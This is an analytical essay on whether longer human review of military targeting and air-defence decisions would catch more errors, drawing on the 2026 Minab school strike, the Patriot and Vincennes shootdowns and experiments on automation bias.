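On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count of 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media had earlier put the toll at 175 or more. Crust News says two missiles hit the school, but the Associated Press (2026) still considered the number of missiles unknown in July.

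The school had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Human Rights Watch (2026) established from satellite images that in 2016 a new wall separated the school from the rest of the compound and the school got its own entrance without a security post. A 2018 image showed a football pitch, playground markings and brightly painted walls. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

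The US target database still listed the school as a military site. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs this database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Each site has an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the school's entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, and that the volume of targets might have overwhelmed the analysts.

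One analyst noticed that the site had changed and in 2019 recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the target database and the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the entry. Some of these reviewers may have missed the change. Others may have seen it but, like the analyst, failed to get it into the database. More review time could have helped only those who missed it.

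US doctrine makes vetting optional, and it is unclear whether anyone vetted the school before the strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. But three people who know the process told the Washington Post that older targets might not have had updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation.

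The doctrine may have made staff more likely to skip a check, because it directs vetting at riskier targets and staff judge risk partly from the existing record. The record for Minab showed a military building on a military base, which gave them little reason to ask for vetting.

Another safeguard had shrunk before the war. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, as Allam recounts in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Spending ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000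 targets would have taken one person about 167 hours, or ten people about 17 hours each.

According to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), two sources told CNN that senior commanders had disregarded warnings that their information was old. The sources said the commanders did so out of "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which also draws on CNN's reporting, says analysts had been unable to update all the information before the strikes began.

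### Human error, bad data or too much trust in Maven

Early accounts blamed people for the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that the strike was probably a common kind of wartime human error. A week later, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and search far more public information than a person can.

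Software with those abilities might have caught the error, but that doesn't excuse how the military used Maven. Albergotti's sources said analysts would normally have requested an automated image comparison only after noticing something odd. That makes the comparison of little use against errors nobody suspects. It's unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

It also isn't certain that software recommended the school. The Washington Post reports that Maven identified targets for the operation, but a former senior defence official told the paper he would be surprised if the building hadn't already been on a target list. Both may be right, since Maven could have taken an old entry, given it coordinates and a priority, and included it in a new list for planners. In that case the software wouldn't have created the error, but it may have made a neglected record look like a current recommendation.

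Bloomberg's investigation put more of the blame on reliance on AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry listed it as a contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. If so, this was automation bias, in that nobody acted because Maven gave no warning.

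Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is reasonable for a product that displays other people's intelligence, but it doesn't answer the complaint about reliance. If staff were counting on Maven to catch old data, and Palantir didn't think Maven was meant to do that, everyone could have done what they thought their job required and still left the data unchecked.

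The evidence for bad data is the strongest, because several news organisations reported it and satellite images confirm that the site had changed. The evidence for overreliance comes mainly from Bloomberg's unnamed officials. The two explanations are compatible, since the old entry explains how the school became a target and misplaced trust in Maven may explain why it remained one. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

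### Would more time have helped?

A reviewer who saw only the database entry would find the building's location and a statement that it belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. The reviewer could check that the coordinates matched the description and that the description fit the aims of the campaign. An hour of checking would reveal no more than a minute, because nothing in the entry would contradict anything else. The only possible clue to an error would be the date of the last update, but that would show only that the entry was old, as a great many others probably were.

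The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. By then the wall was up and there was a football pitch beside the school. If reviewers had that image at a decent resolution, some extra time might well have been enough to notice these features. An analyst spotted the change in 2019, which shows that a person could. Albergotti says that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new photographs, but that would apply to an image from before 2016, not one from 2019.

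Reviewers could also have looked outside the file. Checking the web or a commercial map would have taken a few minutes and might have revealed the school. To do this, they needed permission, an internet connection and a habit of comparing military records with public ones. They also needed enough time, which a goal of 80 targets an hour would not have allowed. A very short limit can therefore make a review useless even when the right evidence is easy to find, though extra time doesn't help if the reviewer never looks beyond the file.

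The clearest shortage of time came earlier, when the target lists were being prepared. If CNN's sources are right, people knew before the war that some of the data was old, and commanders went ahead because updating it would have delayed the lists. If comparing an entry with a recent image takes ten minutes, a team of 20 could have checked the first day's 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours, and all 13,000 in about 108 hours per person, or under three working weeks. Real checks may take longer, and recent images may not exist for every site. But the United States chose when to start this war, so it could conceivably have waited a few days to update the opening list.

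### What changed after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Palantir said the new functions would catch errors "that human review missed". Central Command also added more public information to the targeting process and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

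These changes deal with the problem more directly than a minimum review time would. A reviewer who sees a warning that a "naval facility" has a playground needs only seconds to stop and ask for help. But nobody has published how many outdated entries the new functions catch or how often they raise false alarms. Staff reportedly trusted Maven to flag bad intelligence even when it wasn't built to do so. Now that they have more reason to trust it, they could pay even less attention to entries that pass the automated check.

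Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school today, someone has to change the entry by hand, or the building may appear as a military site in the next list. The analyst's note had no effect in 2019 for much the same reason. But planners using Maven should now see the warning while they are considering the target.

### The Pentagon's findings

The Pentagon had not released its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November 2026, O'Connor reported. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command then kept it, according to members of Congress cited in a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary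 Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November. Meanwhile, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The delay matters for review time because almost everything known about how staff handled the Minab entry comes from anonymous officials, much of it through a few news organisations. The report could show who last approved the entry, which images that person had and how long the check took, though it may not be that thorough. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that military leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. One official told CNN there had been "no detailed analysis".

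## What did the Patriot and Vincennes crews do with the time they had?

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 had about a minute to decide and accepted an incorrect computer classification. The captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which destroyed an Iranian airliner in July 1988, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. His crew told him it was a diving fighter, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code. Waiting a little longer would probably have saved the Tornado, while correcting the Vincennes crew's error required someone to check the data on a screen.

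### Why air defence leaves so little time

In Gaza and at the start of the Iran war, the attackers mostly chose when to strike. A warehouse full of missiles will usually still be there tomorrow, so a planner with doubts can ask for another photograph. An air-defence crew may be looking at something that is about to kill them. The time they have is roughly

t = (D − S) / v

where D is the distance at which they detect the aircraft or missile, S is the distance at which they must fire, and v is its closing speed.

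The Vincennes detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and it approached at five to six miles a minute. Iranian aircraft had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. A captain who wanted to fire before the aircraft came within that range had about six minutes, and his crew needed part of that to notice the track, discuss it and send warnings. The aircraft came almost a mile closer with every ten seconds of further review. A better radar could not have helped much, because the airport was only 47 miles away.

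Holding fire was also dangerous. Iraq had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, and US commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules under which they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. A short review may therefore be unavoidable in air defence, which is a reason to treat defensive fire separately in any rule on review time. But not all of the crews in these cases used the time they had.

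### The Tornado and the missing reply

RAF Tornado ZG710 was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, local time, when a US Patriot battery's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. Such missiles home in on radar signals. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

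The crew did check, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire, but the check depended on equipment and settings that had already failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries but had no codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure in the transponder might have disabled Mode 1 too.

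Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too loose. Programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world, so a jet coming in to land could fit them. The inquiry wanted much tighter criteria, based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the air traffic, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

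The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the crew might have prevented the accident just by waiting, even though studying the symbol for longer would have given them no new information. That is an important difference from the school in Minab, whose database entry would have looked the same after an hour. But if the symbol had been right, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

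### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

Commanders wanted a second look before a Patriot fired again. *Patriot Wars*, by the Army engineering psychologist Hawley (2017), reports that units therefore put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. No missile could then launch until someone switched the launcher back to ready.

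On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for a possible launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. It fired a PAC-3, which has its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

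The safeguard failed because the director thought he could still decide whether to fire after he ordered the launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode, so that order was enough to fire a missile, but he either didn't know about the mode or had forgotten. A minimum review time would have helped only if it had run before the launchers went to ready. An Army board later recommended a formal reprimand for the director because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

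In a third incident, a US F-16 fighter attacked a Patriot radar after the Patriot system mistakenly tracked the aircraft, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that the pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system. The full report is classified, and its public summary gives no decision time for the F-16 or the F/A-18 and does not describe what the F-16 pilot saw in the cockpit.

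### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major fighting, the Defense Science Board found, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With such a ratio, even a very accurate classifier will produce a lot of false alarms compared with real ones:

share of alarms that are false = Fp / (Fp + M)

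F is the number of friendly flights, p is the chance that the system mistakes one of them for a missile, and M is the number of real missiles it detects. The table uses M = 9, on the assumption that the system detects every real missile.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 31% |
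| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 10% |

Even if a system classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, its crews would see 50 alarms, and 41 of them would be friendly aircraft. To keep losses to two friendly aircraft, the crews would have to reject 39 of the 41 false alarms (95%) while accepting all nine real missiles. They would have a minute or less to decide, and they had learned to expect the computer to be right.

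The Patriot record fits this pattern. Patriots destroyed two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But they made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. (The F/A-18 is an awkward fit, because the system reported a missile that didn't exist and then hit a plane that happened to be nearby.) About 60 batteries were monitoring the sky, so there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. The public summary doesn't count the false alarms that crews caught, so the share they caught is unknown.

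The formula also applies to ground targets. If genuine targets are rare among everything the software examines, a large share of its recommended targets can be wrong even when the error rate per person or per building looks tiny.

### Trained to trust the system

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A computer had to run those battles, and few friendly aircraft would have been up there to hit. Patriot works lower, in crowded skies. Hawley and his colleagues advised against using the automatic mode on ordinary aircraft, and the Army's 1984 guidance was not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles came too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic.

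The Army came home pleased with the results, then shortened operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about overreliance on automation in air defence. After the 2003 accidents he noticed a copy on the desk of a senior member of the Army's investigating team, who told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

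The RAF's inquiry and the Defense Science Board both reported that the Army had taught crews to trust Patriot. Training covered generic threats but not false alarms, and Hawley describes much of it as rote drill. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has been watching a quiet screen all day spends part of that minute working out what is going on, which leaves less than a minute for useful review.

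Letting Patriot fire without waiting for people was sometimes justified. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage or casualties. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each step. He worries about crews who distrust the automation as well as crews who trust it blindly.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force added a layer of review by taking away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and making them ask for permission each time. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. In Hawley's view, the decision took Patriot out of the war and did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles.

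The Army later added oversight of firing decisions, put the 2003 incidents into its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Britain began fitting a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and checking each aircraft's IFF after take-off. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot training was still too short, that the Army still reassigned people before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

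### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 local time on 3 July 1988, 27 minutes late, with about 290 people on board. Iran's military also used the airport. The Vincennes was almost underneath the flight's route, exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

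Fogarty's team reconstructed the sequence from tapes recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system, which combines radar, computers and displays. The table gives times in GMT and distances in nautical miles from the ship.

| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | On board the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
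| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The crew starts sending radio warnings. |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter. One of the ship's guns jams. |
| 06:51 | 28 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain decides not to fire yet. |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Soon afterwards, an operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending. |
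| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The ship fires two missiles. They hit the airliner at 13,500 ft. |

Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between detection of the aircraft and impact. The captain, Will Rogers, knew about the aircraft for roughly the last half of that time, but he gave most of his attention to the boats. The Vincennes turned with full rudder at 30 knots to keep its working gun pointed at them, and the turn threw books and loose equipment onto the floor of the combat centre. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, put Rogers's real decision time at under a minute.

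The airliner climbed steadily, stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor and transmitted the same civilian code, 6760, for the whole flight. Rogers heard that it was an F-14, that it was losing height and gaining speed, and that it seemed to be moving into an attack position. In the ten miles before the launch, the airliner gained almost 3,000 feet, but the tactical information coordinator, who reported the descent most insistently, said it was losing 1,000 feet a mile.

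Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed these reports on. Crist found that the adviser had done so for the last minute and 40 seconds without checking them, although the console directly in front of him would have shown the true altitude at once. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

He had too many jobs, as he was responsible for air defence for both the ship and the whole force and also had to relay reports by radio. The officer who might have double-checked the reports was inexperienced and had not finished qualifying for the post. The ship's large screens couldn't display altitude, and so many people were using the internal voice circuit that it was hard to get a message across. One person jumped up and called out that this might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

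The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away, tracking the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew identified the aircraft as a regular airline flight, and others noticed it climbing. Their captain decided it was no threat to his ship. He had an easier job, since the aircraft wasn't heading for him and nobody was shooting at him, but his crew's better judgement in the same few minutes makes it difficult to attribute the mistake to time pressure alone.

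### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

The report of an F-14 probably started with an IFF indicator left pointing at the wrong place. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off, this separate indicator began reading transponder replies from the area around the airport. That area did not move with the airliner, so for almost 90 seconds a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query, and its reply would have looked like the airliner's. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship. The main Aegis record never linked a military code to the airliner.

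Fogarty had more trouble explaining the imaginary descent. He called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment," meaning that the coordinator had decided an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator may have made a simpler mistake, either calling out ranges that others took for altitudes or confusing the two numbers on his own screen. A shrinking range mistaken for an altitude would make the plane seem to be descending.

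Memory may have made things worse. Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea.

The Vincennes crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. But those challenges covered only aircraft that had caused concern. Air traffic controllers in Oman counted at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown. Someone judging by overall traffic would have expected an airliner.

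### Doubts about the inquiry

Fogarty concluded that nobody in the US Navy had been negligent, but wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude reports probably made no difference. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and that this one had ignored every warning. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view is more convincing, because Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles when electronic evidence of a fighter was missing. He was evidently willing to wait while the evidence was incomplete, and a report that the aircraft was climbing would have given him another reason to wait.

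The warnings were weak evidence. They didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, and Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to listen to the distress frequency.

The evidence also has gaps. Iran held the wreckage, and investigators didn't have the flight recorder. More important for measuring review time, they could not extract the display data for the captain, his air-defence adviser or the tactical action officer. The tapes recorded the airliner second by second, but they don't show what these three men looked at or for how long.

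Later writers have questioned the emphasis on stress. A 1992 thesis hosted by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, emphasised the crew's organisation and circumstances instead. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents. Fogarty's findings partly support this argument, since a large screen that doesn't show altitude and an IFF indicator that doesn't follow its target are design problems. But the adviser had a working altitude display in front of him, so poor design can't be the whole explanation.

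The politics of the time are another reason for caution. John Buche, a US diplomat who worked on the aftermath, recalled in an oral history published by ADST that the government was in "full damage-control mode". Crowe argued that Iran bore the main responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, but that doesn't explain why the crew reported a dive.

### Opposite mistakes

In both Patriot shootdowns, the computer output was wrong and people accepted it. The Vincennes crew had largely correct output but acted on what they told one another instead. Telling Patriot crews to trust their computers less might have saved the Tornado, but the same advice would have been dangerous on the Vincennes, where the computer had the right altitude.

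The Vincennes is not a clear case of algorithm aversion, though, because nobody on board seems to have looked at the recorded climb and decided that Aegis was wrong. Senior crew members stopped looking at the data and relied on colleagues who had misread it. Aegis also did not recommend an attack or identify the aircraft as a fighter, and it was not built to do either.

Waiting also worked differently in the two cases. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's changing course would probably soon have corrected the computer's mistake. Rogers did wait about a minute and a half, while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to ten. The evidence on the consoles improved in that time because the aircraft kept climbing, but the reports he heard got worse.

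### What followed the Vincennes shootdown

Fogarty recommended no discipline, but Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to check the information he gave the captain. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names him as Commander Lustig. The letter was the mildest kind, meant to be private and not to affect his career. Crowe advised withdrawing it, partly because it could no longer be private, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed. The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his time in command of the ship.

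In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $62 million to the families of the Iranians who died, according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*.

To address the errors with Aegis, Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty also proposed exercises that mixed simulated airliners with attackers, and a study of how stress affects crews on complex warships. All of these measures would make a short review more useful without making it longer.

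### The Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later, another US cruiser with Aegis shot down an aircraft it had misidentified. Late on 21 December 2024, GMT, USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, adds that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

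The Gettysburg had been in the Red Sea for only a few days. The carrier group had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The group then reassigned some of its strike jets to air defence. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice his concern.

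IFF and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. They tagged the two jets as "unknown", and at least one appeared as an anti-ship missile. In terms of the false-alarm formula, the crew assumed there were zero friendly flights, which implied that every alarm was real.

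Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the identification systems were working, along with distractions, rushed training and poor communication. They found that Hodges had lost his grasp of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it. Air Force Times doesn't say how long he studied either aircraft, but it reports that the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what people had taken for a missile, and that a voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The delay apparently caused no deaths, since both missiles were already in flight within about a minute and nobody fired at the third jet.

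The Navy was harsher on Hodges than it had been on Rogers. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found his decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. Fogarty had used the word "prudent" to approve of Rogers's decision, which killed 290 people. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the published version of the Hodges investigation, so it's hard to tell whether the standard changed or Hodges had better evidence. The Navy said it had taken appropriate accountability actions but declined to describe any besides his removal. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the carrier group.

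Two more such accidents happened in 2026, according to Toropin (2026) in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. In March, during the first days of the Iran war, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters. On 4 December, a US aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile threats. The US military was still investigating the F-16 case two days later, and no decision time has emerged for either incident.

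## Does a longer review catch more errors?

A longer review usually catches more errors if the reviewer has something to check the recommendation against and is free to reject it. In a pilot study, five radiologists made a major miss in 27% of scans when reading at double speed and in 10% at their normal speed. The military evidence is thinner and comes from simulations, most of which limited reviews to a few seconds. People with unlimited time but no extra evidence still deferred to a machine whose recommendations were random.

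### Why hurried reviewers miss things

People who decide sooner have gathered less evidence, so they make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off and study it in, among other tasks, the search for weapons in X-rays of luggage. In the simplest model, a screener checks one object at a time and stops on finding a knife, so the screener can finish early if the bag contains one but must otherwise search the whole bag. A time limit therefore mostly cuts short the search of bags that look harmless.

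Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices uncover X-ray images piece by piece with a mouse, with either five or ten seconds per bag. People with ten seconds were better at telling which bags held weapons, and people with five uncovered less of the harmless bags before deciding. For half of the bags, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time advised them whether there was a weapon, and its advice made their performance worse overall.

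A reviewer has to find something wrong to reject a recommended target, but can accept it after finding nothing. A reviewer who runs out of time will therefore tend to accept the target, unless the rules treat an unfinished review as a rejection.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation in which searchers have one threshold for how much evidence makes something a target and another for how long to look before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one. Radiologists and airport screeners do this too. The effect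 tends to be stronger when people learn after each image whether they were right, because the feedback teaches them how rare targets are.

Better software makes wrong recommendations rarer, which could lower the share of them that reviewers catch. Suppose Wolfe's miss rates carried over to targeting. If software gets 500 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, reviewers who miss 7% of those errors let 35 through. If it gets only ten wrong, reviewers miss 30% of them and let three through. The better software is still much safer, but the errors that get through fall only about twelvefold while the error rate falls fiftyfold. The real numbers could be quite different, since spotting a gun in a suitcase isn't much like noticing that a file is out of date. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found a similar pattern with automated advice, in which people made more automation-bias errors with an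 aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

The evidence is mixed on whether making people slow down fixes this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forced slower responses and pairs of searchers working together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite work in which forced delays did reduce the bias. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines another remedy, inserting known targets into the queue, but in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* such test cases did no better than a second reader.

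### Cadets, drones and time limits

The most direct military evidence comes from Kahn and colleagues' experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025, 236 cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

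In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Both trial totals include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience with it.

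Both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, much more often. Kahn and colleagues recorded it in about 45% of trials, with almost no difference between cadets and the public. They caution that some people may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the algorithm.

Participants had either seven or ten seconds per aircraft. The experiment shows that people can often resist bad advice under a tight time limit, but it had no unhurried group, so it can't show whether a longer review would have helped.

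The experiment is also only modest evidence about officers in combat. The cadets were students in their twenties who took part for a tiny amount of course credit and typically finished in 12 minutes. They weren't under fire or under pressure to produce more targets. They were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but say they can't prove it. The experiment also tested only whether people acted on a wrong recommendation, not whether they would notice a problem the software had failed to flag. Central Command staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag problems.

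Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of trials) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). That is sensible if the description is true, but if armed forces overstate a system's accuracy, reviewers could catch fewer of its errors. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a name from Lavender sees the machine's answer first.

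In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators, with either four or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, and with or without AI advice. Participants attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong and 60% where they had to weigh enemies against civilians. Neither the time limit nor the AI made a significant difference. Participants evidently needed no more than four seconds for the clear-cut cases. The dilemmas had no single right answer, so the attack rate doesn't show whether haste made those decisions worse. The shorter limit did make participants feel slightly less responsible for their decisions in the dilemmas.

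In other simulations, time pressure made people rely more on automation. Participants in Rice, Keller and colleagues' *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009) looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid. Relying on it more improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people planning simulated missile strikes also used the automation more under time pressure, though the way they solved the problem didn't clearly change.

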